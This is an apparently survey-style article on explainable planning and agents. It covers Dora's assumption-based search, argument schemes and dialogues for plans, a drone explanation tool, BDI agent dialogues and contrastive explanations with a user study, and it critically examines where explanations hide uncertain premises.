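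In the main example, Dora's explanation consists of four assumptions: meeting rooms typically have containers, containers typically have magazines, this meeting room has a container, and the magazine is in it. Dora then looks for a person and asks about each assumption. If the answers are yes, it updates its map and its general knowledge. One person's answer can therefore change where Dora looks in future searches. Hanheide and colleagues acknowledge that a lie would mislead it.

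### What happened in the office

Hanheide and colleagues tested Dora in two offices, a meeting room and a corridor. Each exploration or search run started without a map. A run failed if an operator had to intervene or the robot stood still for more than five minutes.

| Task | Condition | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the building | Laser only | 3 | 3 |
| | Laser and camera | 4 | 4 |
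| Identify the type of each room | Laser only | 3 | 3 |
| | Laser and camera | 3 | 3 |
| Find the magazine | In the meeting room | 14 | 7 |
| | In an office | 7 | 4 |
| Explain a failed search | Magazine hidden | 7 | 6 |
| Verify an explanation | Office door shut | 2 | 1 |

(These add up to 43 runs. The paper's total is 46, probably because it counts three failed searches again as tests of explanation.)

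Using only its laser, Dora took an average of 600 seconds to identify all the rooms and had to ask people in every run. Adding the camera cut the average to 206 seconds, and Dora asked only about the meeting room. This is good evidence that Dora asks people when it is unsure and not otherwise.

The search results are harder to interpret. Dora did about equally well whether the magazine was in a likely place or an unlikely one, but only seven runs used the unlikely place. The designers had also set the probability of 0.8 by hand, because Dora could recognise only objects with flat surfaces and they had no other suitable object common in meeting rooms. Flat batteries caused two of the ten failures, planning delays caused five, and perception errors caused three. Hanheide and colleagues did not compare Dora with a robot that planned without assumptions, so the success rate does not show how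 much the assumptions helped.

To test Dora's explanations, the researchers used the three searches that had failed because of perception errors and seven more in which they had hidden the magazine on a shelf in the meeting room. According to the paper's text, Dora explained nine of the ten failures, but the results table contains explanations for only eight. In one of the other two runs, the planner ran out of memory. In the other, Dora mistook something else for the magazine and believed that it had succeeded, so it had no failure to explain.

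Producing an explanation counted as success whether or not the explanation was true. In the seven runs with the hidden magazine, the explanation that Dora ranked as most likely was:

- that the magazine was in a container in the meeting room, in two runs
- that there was no magazine to find, in three runs
- that a route was blocked or led nowhere, in one run
- nothing, in the run that exhausted the memory.

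Only the first of these is close to the truth. In one of those two runs, the experimenters had shut Dora in the meeting room and told it what kind of room it was. This affected Dora's explanation, because Dora concludes that the magazine is hidden if it is sure that it has searched a meeting room, and that there is no magazine if it is less sure. In one of the ordinary failures, Dora explained that the magazine was in a container in the meeting room, when it was in an office that Dora had failed to enter. Hanheide and colleagues call this explanation sensible, and it was, given the information Dora had, but a person who acted on it would have searched the wrong room.

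Dora ranks its explanations by probability, but some of the probabilities have little basis. The container explanation in the run behind the shut door scored 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65. The 0.8 is the probability of a magazine being in a meeting room, reused for a magazine being in a container. Hanheide and colleagues write that how to assign probabilities to new general assumptions is an open question.

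In both verification runs, Dora searched, failed, found an explanation and planned how to check it. It asked all four questions in one run and stopped after the second in the other. However, Dora cannot verify that something does not exist, which was its preferred explanation in several of the runs with the hidden magazine.

### Preconditions that depend on arguments

Dora represents an uncertain precondition with a probability. Such a precondition can also be something people would argue about. *Defeasible Argumentation-based Epistemic Planning with Preferences* (Teze, Godo and Simari, 2025) describes planners that use defeasible logic to decide whether an action's preconditions hold.

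In their example, a cooking robot may order ingredients only from a supermarket that it has reason to suggest. The local supermarket is open, which is a reason to suggest it, but its products are poor, which is a reason not to. The two people in the house weigh these reasons differently. Rocio gives "open" a priority of 0.6 and "poor products" 0.4, while Aldo gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The robot follows Rocio's preferences at lunchtime and Aldo's otherwise.

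At lunchtime, the argument for the supermarket wins, so the robot can order the ingredients, receive them and cook. At other times, the argument against it wins and the robot is not allowed to order. It could still cook with ingredients from the store cupboard, but the example lists none, so the robot has no plan. An explanation could trace the decision not to order back through the argument: "I did not order because the products are poor, and outside lunchtime I give that more weight than whether the shop is open."

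Rules with exceptions can also describe the effects of actions. The arrival of a delivery box is a reason to believe that the food is at home, unless the restaurant sent the wrong order. The designer doesn't have to build every such exception into the action "receive a delivery".

The robot uses Rocio's preferences if "it is lunchtime" is among the facts it holds true, and Aldo's otherwise. A robot with a broken clock would therefore follow Aldo's preferences at noon, and its explanation could still leave out that it did not know the time, as with the hospital robot's illegible roster.

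### Who gets to see the assumption

The planner of Kakas, Miller and Toni hides its assumptions from users, while Pellier and Fiorino's agents show theirs to each other. Teze and colleagues propose an architecture with a module for explanations, which can be diagrams or text. The designer decides whether an explanation includes the facts that the robot did not know.

A0 comes closest to giving users what they need because it returns assumptions together with actions, at the moments when the assumptions matter. The commuter could text a friend "home by seven if the subway is running" directly from its output. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues mention coordinating with friends and family as a reason to make such plans, but they did not try this with anyone.

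Dora is the only one of these systems that asked a person about its assumptions. It did so to get information, and the experiments did not test whether the person understood what the robot was doing. The question "Is there a magazine in the container?" reveals the assumption but not why Dora is asking. The person might answer more carefully if Dora added what its planner has already recorded: "I searched this room and did not see the magazine, so I am assuming that it is in a container."

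## Explaining a plan through argument schemes and dialogue

Researchers at the University of Rochester recorded more than 13 hours of conversations in which pairs of people planned train schedules by voice, without seeing each other. *Arguing About Plans* (Ferguson and Allen, 1994) reports that none of the speakers described a plan simply as a sequence of actions. They named goals, stated relevant facts, pointed out problems with each other's proposals and left many details unsaid. Ferguson and Allen therefore treat a plan as a defeasible argument that certain actions will achieve certain goals. A person and a program can criticise and repair this argument together.

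In their example, two planners have to get medical supplies onto a ship that leaves some time between 4:00 and 6:00. A train would bring the supplies to the port at 5:00. A truck would arrive at 3:00 but cost three times as much.

The preconditions for loading are that the supplies and the ship are both at the dock. A rule in this system may include all, some or none of an action's preconditions, and the argument for the train uses a rule that includes only the supplies. One planner objects that the ship might leave at 4:00, in which case the loading will fail. This objection defeats the argument for the train because it takes more of the preconditions into account. The other planner replies that the ship might not leave until 6:00. The reply is as specific as the objection, so neither defeats the other. The truck arrives before the ship can leave, so the argument for the truck faces no such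 objection, and the planners can agree on it if they accept the cost.

The two departure times are competing hypothetical premises, but they come up only when somebody objects. A listener who heard only the first argument for the train would not learn that the plan depended on the ship.

### Templates for arguments and objections

An argument scheme is a template for a common type of argument, and its critical questions are the standard ways of challenging it. For example, "Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam, so he did" follows a scheme in which one critical question is whether Jan is honest. Asking a critical question shifts the burden of proof, so the argument is not justified until someone answers the question.

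Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, provide four schemes for explaining a plan, each of which answers one critical question:

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The actions lead step by step from the initial state to the goal state; all the goals hold there; the sequence achieves them | The plan is a solution | CQ1: Is it possible for the plan to be a solution? |
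| Action | The action's preconditions hold in the current state | We can execute the action in this state | CQ2: Is it possible to execute the action? |
| State | Executing an action in the current state makes some facts true and others false, which results in state S | S is true | CQ3: Is it possible to have state S? |
| Goal | Executing an action leads to the next state; the goal holds there | The action achieves the goal | CQ4: Is it possible to achieve the goal? |

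The user starts with CQ1 and can then question the premises of any argument the planner has given. Each question attacks an argument, and the planner's answer attacks the question. Mahesar and Parsons show that the plan argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the plan is valid, meaning that every precondition holds when the planner needs it and the plan achieves its goals.

### From Unstack(A, B) to a dialogue

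Block A is on block B, B is on C, and C is on the table. The goal is to have C on A, with A and B on the table. The plan is Unstack(A, B), Unstack(B, C), Stack(C, A), where unstacking a block puts it on the table.

The preconditions of Unstack(A, B) are that A is on B and that A is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Both hold in the initial state, S1, so the conclusion of the action argument is that the planner can execute Unstack(A, B). In the table below, S2 is the state after this action. The first two rows follow Mahesar and Parsons's example, and the other two continue it under their rules.

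| User's question | Planner's answer |
|---|---|
| CQ1: Is it possible for this plan to be a solution? | Plan argument: the three actions lead from S1 to a state where all the goals hold. |
| CQ2: Is it possible to execute Unstack(A, B)? | Action argument: in S1, A is clear and A is on B. |
| CQ2: Is it possible to execute Unstack(B, C)? | Action argument: in S2, B is clear and B is on C. |
| CQ3: Is it possible to have S2? | State argument: executing Unstack(A, B) in S1 puts A on the table and leaves B clear. |

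The last two answers show that the plan starts with A because the planner has to clear B before moving it. But a user who asks about the first action learns only that it is possible, and has to ask about the second to find out what the first is for.

An earlier version of the action scheme, in Mahesar and Parsons's *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020), came closer to answering "why?". It also included the goal that the action achieves, and concluded that the planner "should" execute the action. However, it does not fit an action that only prepares for another one. When the driver fills the tank before turning the key, filling the tank does not itself achieve the goal of a running engine. Mahesar and Parsons leave contrastive questions, such as "why this action rather than that one?", to future work.

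The proof that the explanation of a valid plan is acceptable assumes a rational user, defined as one who accepts every argument in the grounded extension and believes only the facts in the planning model. The dialogue also ends with "Explanation is acceptable" when the user has no more questions, whether the user is satisfied or has given up.

### How the same structure explains success and failure

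When the planner cannot answer a question, Mahesar and Parsons's dialogue concludes that the plan is invalid, but this conclusion does not identify the faulty premise. *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-based Argumentation* (Fan, 2018) describes a method that identifies it. The method translates a planning problem into ABA, so that a single dispute tree can provide both the plan and its explanation.

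The designer fixes the number of steps in advance and allows one action at each step. The ABA framework then contains three types of assumption:

- **The agent takes a particular action at a particular step.** The contraries are any other action at that step and any unmet precondition.
- **A precondition is not met.** The contrary is that the precondition holds, which the planner has to prove.
- **A fact stays true from one step to the next.** The contrary is that the fact has become false.

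The planned actions, together with assumptions about which facts stay true, form an argument that the agent will reach the goal. Fan proves that the planning problem has a solution if and only if such an argument belongs to an admissible set whose members all help to defend it. The plan consists of the actions assumed in that set.

Fan's example is the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two discs and three rods. The small disc starts on top of the large one on the left rod. Suppose the goal is to have the small disc on the middle rod and the large one on the right, and the plan moves them there in that order. In the dispute tree, the opponent objects that the large disc is not clear when the agent wants to move it. The proponent replies that the first move cleared it, which also explains why the small disc has to move first.

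Another plan moves the small disc to the right rod and then puts the large disc on top of it. The proponent can show that both discs are clear and that the large disc is still on the left rod. However, a disc can go only on a larger one, and the proponent cannot prove that the large disc is smaller than the small one. The proponent cannot answer this objection, which explains why the plan fails.

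The tree is less helpful for explaining why the agent chose one possible move over another. The opponent can object that the agent could have made a different move, but the proponent replies only with the planned move and gives no reason for preferring it.

### A drone that answers its operator

The Scrutable Autonomous Systems project turned such arguments into a conversation in English. *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* (Caminada, Kutlak et al., 2014) describes the project's tool, which explains a drone's decisions to a human operator. The drone has to photograph an area and would then normally land at its base, but in the paper's example it announces that it will fly to airfield B instead.

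The operator asks why the base was rejected, and the tool answers that the drone has a malfunction and must land immediately. The operator then asks about airfield A, and the tool replies that visibility there is too low for a visual landing. When the operator asks about an automated landing at A, the tool says this is impossible because "no Instrumental Landing System detected at airfield A".

These answers come from a proof dialogue, a procedure for showing that an argument belongs to the grounded extension. One side defends the argument and the other objects, until the defence rests on arguments that nothing defeats. The tool stores its knowledge as rules such as "lvA --> -vlpA", which means that low visibility at airfield A rules out a visual landing there. A language generator translates the rules into English, but it can't translate English into the program's symbols, so the operator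 still has to type those. The question about an automated landing was typed as "Why rejected alpA?"

The tool also lets the operator add knowledge, after which the system can make a new plan. Caminada and colleagues point out that a person often has information that the system needs, but does not know what the system lacks. The answer about the landing system shows how a dialogue can reveal such a gap, because the operator can see from the word "detected" that the conclusion depends on what the drone could sense. An operator who knows that airfield A has a working landing system could correct the drone. If the answer had been "airfield A has no landing system", the operator would have had less reason to suspect the sensors.

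The sample conversation covers only the options the drone rejected. It includes no reason to think airfield B is suitable, so the operator cannot tell whether the drone has checked the visibility there or has no information against landing.

Caminada and colleagues also changed which conclusions people can attack. In Modgil and Prakken's framework, nobody can directly attack the conclusion of a strict step. The drone tool allows this attack if any earlier step was defeasible. They expect people to find this more natural, but they report no test of it in their paper.

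### Plans that break some rules

A valid plan may still break rules that the agent is supposed to follow. In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that has several goals and is subject to norms, which are obligations and prohibitions that certain actions trigger.

In the example, the agent wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. It can't submit the report while on strike because it has to be at the office to submit it. If it uses company funding, it must attend a meeting, and if it takes a theory test, it must attend an interview. If it takes maternity leave, it must not go to the office or attend meetings. The agent ranks the report above the ban on going to the office, and the interview above the meeting.

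| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms violated | Justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | None | No |
| 2 | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |
| 3 | Report, certificate | Attend the meeting; stay away from the office | Yes |
| 4 | Strike, certificate | Attend the meeting | Yes |

Every goal a plan fails to achieve and every norm it violates attacks the argument for that plan. Goals and norms also attack each other when they conflict, unless the agent ranks the target above the attacker. A plan is justified if its argument is credulously accepted. Plan 1 violates no norms but is not justified, because it fails to obtain the certificate and no other goal or norm conflicts with that goal.

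The best justified plan achieves the most important goals. If the agent's ranking is too incomplete to compare the goals, the best plan achieves the largest number of them. The agent breaks ties by choosing the plan that violates the less important norms, or the fewest norms if the ranking is insufficient. Plans 2, 3 and 4 each achieve two goals, but plan 3 violates one more norm than the other two, so plans 2 and 4 tie for best.

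Because this criterion compares goals first, it favours goals over norms even when the agent ranks neither higher. Suppose two justified plans differ only in that one achieves a goal and the other complies with a norm that conflicts with that goal. The agent will choose the first plan and violate the norm, because that plan achieves one more goal.

The agent explains its choice in a proof dialogue for credulous acceptance. The first objection to plan 4 is that the agent does not submit the report, and the reply is that it goes on strike instead. The second objection is that it misses the meeting, and the reply is that it attends the interview. But the agent could defend plan 3 equally well. The report is its reason for not striking and for going to the office, and the interview is its reason for missing the meeting. The dialogue therefore shows why plan 4 is justified, but not why it is better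 than plan 3. To show that, the agent would have to add that plan 3 achieves as many goals but violates one more norm.

Some of these conflicts depend on timing. The interview is a reason to miss the meeting only if it takes up all the time in which the agent could have attended. *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos et al., 2019) also uses timing to identify conflicts between goals, and between goals and norms.

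### When a precondition is unknown

These methods, apart from Ferguson and Allen's, mostly assume that the planner's model is complete and correct. If the robot stacking the blocks cannot see the top of A, it does not know whether A is clear. The action argument for Unstack(A, B) has the premise that the action's preconditions hold in S1, which now includes the hypothetical premise that A is clear.

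Mahesar and Parsons's model cannot represent a fact whose truth is unknown. A state is a list of true facts, and the planner treats everything not on the list as false. If the designer leaves out "A is clear", the planner cannot execute Unstack(A, B). If the designer includes it, the planner will present it as a fact.

Suppose the designer includes it. When the user asks CQ2, whether Unstack(A, B) is possible, the planner answers that A is clear and on B. The user can challenge this answer only with CQ3, which asks whether S1 is possible. That question exposes the hypothetical premise, but the planner has no argument to answer it, because a state argument explains how an action produced a state, and no action produced S1. Mahesar and Parsons assume that the user already knows the initial state is true. Read literally, though, their rules still let the user ask, and the dialogue then ends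 with "Plan is invalid", even if A is clear. Asking about a later state only leads back to S1.

The wording of CQ3 adds to the difficulty. It is possible that A is clear, so the literal answer is yes. But a state argument concludes that the state is true, and the planner does not know whether it is. The difference between being possible and being true doesn't matter when the model is complete.

To answer honestly, the planner would need a way to mark a fact as assumed, a reply that discloses the assumption, and a verdict between "valid" and "invalid". It could then answer, "I am assuming that A is clear because I cannot see the top of it. If something is on A, the first action will fail." The user would also need a way to supply the missing fact, as the drone's operator can. At present, someone who can see a toy on top of A does not count as a rational user, because they believe something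 that is not in the model. Some agents built from beliefs and goals look for such disagreements by comparing their beliefs with the user's.

Fan's method is more cautious because it treats a precondition as unmet until the planner proves it is met. The dispute tree would trace the plan's failure to the precondition "A is clear", but it would look the same if the robot had seen something on A. A designer could instead make "A is clear" an assumption too, with "A is not clear" as its contrary. The plan would then hold credulously, and the tree would show the assumption as the proponent's reply.

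*Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation* (2024) concerns systems that learn from experience, so their knowledge is never guaranteed to be correct. Their knowledge of causes holds only under certain conditions, and the paper treats situations that would block the path to a goal as attacks on the plan.

### Asking a person to check

Some critical questions are for the user to answer. *Argumentation for Evaluative Explanations of PDDL Plans* (Collins) adds a layer of arguments to a planner to handle faults that the planner's model does not cover. In the paper's example, two warehouse robots have to deliver four packages, and one fails to pick up package 4. A human overseer has to decide whether to stop work and fix the robot.

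The scheme for this decision has four premises: the system received a fault signal, the overseer confirmed the fault, the fault affects a goal, and the system recommends intervention for this type of fault. One of its critical questions is whether the user can see the fault. This question lets a person check the unknown fact, a step the blocks dialogue lacks. The program also infers from the order of the actions that the failed pick-up affects only the delivery of package 4.

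Users can change the scheme, for example so that a fault justifies intervention only if it affects both of two particular deliveries. Under such a rule, the program recommends no intervention. Its full explanation includes the effect on package 4. The short one omits every premise that turned out true, leaving only the statements that the robot does not affect the other three deliveries and that no intervention is needed. An overseer who read only the short version would not learn that package 4 was not going to arrive.

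Collins tested the program's speed and found no significant difference between the smallest and largest planning problems. Collins left user studies for later, so it is still unknown whether warehouse staff would find the arguments easier to understand and update, as Collins claims. Mahesar and Parsons hope that their explanations will help people trust planners, but their 2021 paper has no user test, and neither does Fan's. Caminada and colleagues also do not test their claim that a non-technical user can understand the reasons behind the drone's plan.

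Shams and colleagues planned to measure how likely people are to accept the agent's recommendation. That would show whether the explanations are persuasive, but people may also accept a bad plan. In a more demanding test based on the blocks example, researchers could put a small object on top of A where the planner cannot detect it. They could then measure whether being able to question the planner makes people more likely to notice that the plan will fail than seeing only the list of actions does.

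## Agents that explain their goals and beliefs

The blocks planner in the previous section cannot handle a user who believes something that is not in its model. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) start with an agent and a person who hold different accounts of what happened, and use a dialogue to look for the point where the accounts differ. The method is for BDI agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Desires are goals the agent would like to achieve, and intentions are goals it has committed to.

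### From percept to action

Dennis and Oren work with a small programming language, SimpleBDI. A program is a set of plans with priorities. Each plan has a guard, which lists beliefs that the agent must hold or lack, followed by some changes to the agent's beliefs and at most one action. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It takes in percepts, which are reports from outside the program, and adds or removes beliefs accordingly.
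2. It selects a plan with the highest priority among those whose guards are satisfied.
3. It makes the plan's changes to its beliefs and carries out the action.

SimpleBDI stores a goal as a belief, such as "my goal is to reach the sampling site", which plans can add and remove. In the main example, a Mars rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a sampling site and drill. It starts with three percepts: it is at the start, the terrain is safe, and a message asks for a sample. The longer version of the paper, Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, traces the run:

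| Cycle | Beliefs that satisfy the guard | Action | New beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A message asks for a sample | None | Goal: reach the site |
| 2 | At the start; terrain safe; goal: reach the site | Drive to the waypoint | At the waypoint |
| 3 | At the waypoint; terrain safe; goal: reach the site | Drive to the site | At the site; goal: take a sample |
| 4 | At the site; goal: take a sample | Drill | None |

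An agent can explain any action by citing the beliefs and goal behind it: "I drove to the waypoint because I was at the start, the terrain was safe and I had to reach the site." The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes this as the typical method. The program logs the agent's mental states and actions, and an algorithm later selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log. The explanation is faithful because those beliefs triggered the plan.

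However, the rover receives no percepts after the first cycle. In cycle 3, its belief that the terrain is safe dates from before it moved. Its belief that it is at the waypoint comes from the plan in cycle 2, which adds this belief whether or not the drive succeeds. If the wheels slipped, the rover would drill in the wrong place and explain that it was at the site. Both beliefs are hypothetical premises, but the program stores them in the same form as observations. *SPA* (2020), which describes BDI agents in virtual environments, uses the word "belief" because the agent's knowledge may be wrong. An explanation worded as "I was at the site" rather than "I believed I was at the site" hides this possibility.

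### How a goal becomes an intention

The rover has one job, so its program does not show how an agent chooses between goals. Morveli-Espinoza, Possebom and Tacla (2020), in *Argumentation-based Agents that Explain their Decisions*, use arguments for this. A goal has to pass through four stages, and it stops at the first one it fails:

| Status | What the goal needs |
|---|---|
| Active | An accepted argument for pursuing it |
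| Pursuable | No accepted argument that it is impossible |
| Chosen | No conflict with other goals, or the highest value |
| Executive | A plan whose conditions hold |

An active goal corresponds to a desire, and an executive goal corresponds to an intention. The two stages in between let the agent explain at which stage a goal failed, not just that it never became an intention.

In one example, a robot called BOB takes severely injured people to hospital after a disaster and sends others to a shelter. It finds a man with an open fracture of the arm. A broken bone is normally a severe injury, but a broken arm normally is not. An open fracture is always severe. The argument from the open fracture therefore prevails, so the hospital goal becomes active and the shelter goal does not.

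BOB stores the arguments behind each change of status. A partial explanation contains only the arguments that BOB accepted, while a complete explanation also contains the defeated arguments and the attacks. When someone asks why BOB took the man to hospital instead of the shelter, the two answers are roughly these:

- **Partial:** He had a fractured bone, it was in his arm, and it was an open fracture. He was therefore severely injured, so I took him to hospital.
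- **Complete:** He had a fractured bone, which might be severe. It was in his arm, so it might not be. But it was an open fracture, which is always severe, so I took him to hospital.

The partial answer leaves out the objection and the reply. It still mentions the arm, but a listener can't tell that this fact counted against the hospital. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues point out that even the complete answer covers only half of the question, because the reasons for rejecting the shelter are stored with the shelter goal. BOB has to combine the two records to answer the whole question.

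The formal version of the example does not quite support this result. Under the paper's definition of attack, "severe" and "not severe" attack each other, even when one of them follows from a rule without exceptions. This gives a second preferred extension, in which the injury is not severe and the man goes to the shelter. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues report only one extension, and the arguments they store for the explanation omit the attack on the open fracture. The omission is necessary under their wording but does not follow from their definition.

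### The missing bed

BOB's incomplete information matters at the next stage. It has a record that no hospital bed is available for the man, and another that a new bed has been supplied, which normally means one is available. These records support opposite conclusions and neither is stronger, so there are two preferred extensions, one in which the hospital goal is possible and one in which it is not. BOB picks the first because the second would block the goal.

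BOB adopts "a bed is available" as a hypothetical premise because it suits the goal, much as the office agent assumed whatever would justify a refusal. Both of the explanations given in words leave out the bed because they cover only the stage at which the hospital goal became active. The formal definitions require them to cover all four stages. The partial explanation would then include the new bed but not the conflicting record. The complete explanation would include both, so a supervisor could see the conflict and telephone the hospital. Even the complete explanation would omit why BOB chose one over the other, since the program stores the arguments but not the rule for choosing an extension.

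The record of conflicts between goals has a larger gap. BOB has also received a call for help from another zone. Both goals are pursuable, but BOB chooses only the hospital because of a stored belief that this goal is the most valuable. The designer supplies this belief as a fact, with no argument for it. The record for the other goal shows that BOB did not choose it, but the reason is left blank. If the person who called for help asked why BOB did not come, the "complete" explanation would contain nothing about the choice. BOB could fill this gap by copying the argument for the chosen goal into the record for the other goal.

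The stages work well when an argument stops a goal. BOB can't take anyone who weighs more than 80 kilos to hospital. If the man weighed 85, the hospital goal would become active and then fail because of his weight, while the shelter goal would fail earlier because his injury was severe. BOB would then have no goal for him. A designer could read the two records together and see exactly which rules had left him without help. Morveli-Espinoza and colleagues did not test the explanations with users.

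### Searching for a disagreement

BOB's complete explanation gives every listener the same arguments, whereas Dennis and Oren's dialogue adapts to what the listener already believes. They note that people do this in conversation by skipping what the other person knows. Each participant has an account of the run, called a trace, which covers the percepts, beliefs, plans and actions at each moment. Each also keeps a record, empty at first, of what the other has asserted and denied.

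The dialogue starts with a question about why an action did or did not happen. The possible moves then follow the agent's cycle backwards:

- To explain an action, a participant names the plan that triggered it.
- To explain a plan, a participant gives the beliefs that satisfied its guard.
- To explain a belief, a participant names the percept or the plan that added it.
- To dispute a belief, a participant denies it and names the percept or plan that removed it.
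- To dispute a plan, a participant names another plan that ran or should have taken precedence.

In an invented run, the rover reaches the waypoint, where a new percept removes its belief that the terrain is safe, and the rover stops. Its supervisor has the same program but has not seen that percept.

1. The supervisor asks why the rover did not drive to the site.
2. The rover asks why the supervisor thinks it should have done so.
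3. The supervisor names the plan for driving from the waypoint to the site.
4. The rover asks why that plan should have run.
5. The supervisor answers that the rover was at the waypoint, the terrain was safe and the goal was to reach the site.
6. The rover denies that it believed the terrain was safe at that time.
7. When the supervisor asks why, the rover presents the percept that removed the belief.

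Here the listener lacks information. The supervisor had assumed that the terrain was still safe, and the dialogue revealed this assumption without covering the rest of the rover's log. With a different supervisor, the dialogue might have ended at step 3, because the rover had no such plan or gave another plan priority.

Dennis and Oren designed the dialogue so that at least one participant can locate a disagreement if there is one, or establish that there is none. The disagreement found need not be the earliest, and if there are several, the participants may have to update their beliefs and repeat the dialogue. The method does not cover how to update those beliefs. Unlike the conversations with the drone in the previous section, it has no formal basis in argumentation, so it does not determine whose account is better supported.

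The dialogue stops at percepts. Dennis and Oren treat the agent's trace as correct, so they attribute any difference between the traces to an error on the user's side. This is reasonable if the question is what the rover perceived. But if the supervisor's own camera shows firm, level ground, the rover's sensor may be faulty, and the dialogue has no move for arguing that a percept was false. If the rover and the supervisor both wrongly believe that the terrain is safe, their traces agree and the dialogue has no difference to explain.

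### Computing why the agent did one thing instead of another

The supervisor in the example had a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses such alternatives to shorten explanations. In the contrastive question "why did you do X instead of F?", the alternative F is called the foil. Planners can answer similar questions about whole plans.

The method uses a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal down into options, subgoals and actions. In the example, an agent wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if a staff card is available, decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?"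 has six parts:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred getting its own card to getting a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", only two of these reasons remain, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to get that one. To select them, the program finds the lowest point in the tree where the branches for X and F separate. It keeps the reasons relevant to that choice and to the steps from there down to X. It removes goals that X and F both serve and reasons for choices higher up. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because someone who asks about X presumably found nothing odd in what came before it.

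If the user does not name a foil, the program finds every action the agent could have started with instead of X at some choice in the tree. It works out the contrastive answer for each action and keeps every reason that appears in at least one answer.

Winikoff compared the lengths of contrastive and full explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanations had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same as the full ones got longer.

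The filter can remove an uncertain premise. Suppose the agent has only assumed that Ann is out. The contrastive answer about the two cards omits this assumption because both cards lead to the kitchen. A user who knows that Ann is in her office would discover the mistake from the full answer or by asking about office coffee, but not from the contrastive answer.

In the basic definition, the program infers the preferences in these answers from the agent's choices. If two options were available and the agent took one, the program concludes that the agent preferred it, so "I preferred my own card" means only that the agent chose it. The 2022 version of SimpleBDI picks at random between plans of equal priority, and a preference reported for such a choice would be false. Winikoff notes that designers can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would let the agent explain,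 for instance, that it chose the kitchen because the coffee there is free.

### What people made of the explanations

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. Of 161 responses, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers to two sets of questions about trust. Excluding these left 104 responses, or about 35 in each of three groups, which read full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Excluding people for inconsistent answers about trust is a weakness, since trust was also an outcome.

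Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had read an explanation also rated its quality, its level of detail and their understanding. A longer questionnaire measured trust in each system on a five-point scale. At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

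| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust | Higher for both systems (medians 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone) |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Quality of the explanation | No significant difference |
| Suitable level of detail | No significant difference |
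| Direct preference | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |

The gain in trust is about half a point on the five-point scale. Winikoff gives no standardised effect sizes and elsewhere in the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, so the gain for each system is uncertain. The result for understanding is weak because, if the six tests were independent, at least one would be significant about a quarter of the time even with no real effect.

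Two scenarios show why people sometimes preferred the full explanation. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula." This explains why the robot did not toss the pancake, which few people would have asked, but omits that the first side was ready. In the other, the drone has agreed to guide a rescue worker but flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it was not yet at the station, which explains why it did not start charging. Anyone wondering why it had left the rescue worker would want to know that its battery was low, which only the full explanation included. Winikoff suggests the mismatch in the pancake scenario as a reason for the result, and recommends letting users name the foil.

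Winikoff expected people who read no explanations to trust the systems less, but their trust did not differ significantly from that of either other group. In the spatula and charging scenarios, they were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read full explanations. Winikoff describes full explanations as reducing trust, but the difference in trust itself was not significant. Explanations therefore had no clear benefit over giving none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

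Another possible reason is that participants had already read most of the relevant facts in the description of each scenario, so they had little to learn from the explanations. For example, they read that the robot had no mixer, and then that it mixed the ingredients by hand because it didn't have one. The full explanations in the last two scenarios also contained what looks like a mistake, giving the drone's task as guiding a rescue worker when the request was to deliver supplies.

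All six decisions were sensible, so more trust was the right response, and the study can't show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision. Participants also didn't have to predict what the system would do next, which is the test Langley and colleagues proposed. A version in which the drone's battery reading was wrong, and some participants had the information to notice, would be closer to the situations where people need explanations.

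### Explaining what an agent will not do

In a dangerous workplace, people want some explanations before the agent acts. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design for robots that can explain why they did something or why they will not do something. All the robot's information passes through a central component with two parts. A BDI agent makes the main decisions, and an "Explainer" records the sensor data, the resulting beliefs and the plans they triggered. The design limits machine learning to narrower tasks such as classifying images.

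In Luckcuck and colleagues' example, a rover measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste and has to keep a set distance from the drums. An inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint. The Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, which the researchers call a dry run. The relevant plan fails, and the Explainer reports that, according to the rover's map, the waypoint is too close to a drum. An inspector could check safety rules one by one this way, first in a simulation and then on the robot.

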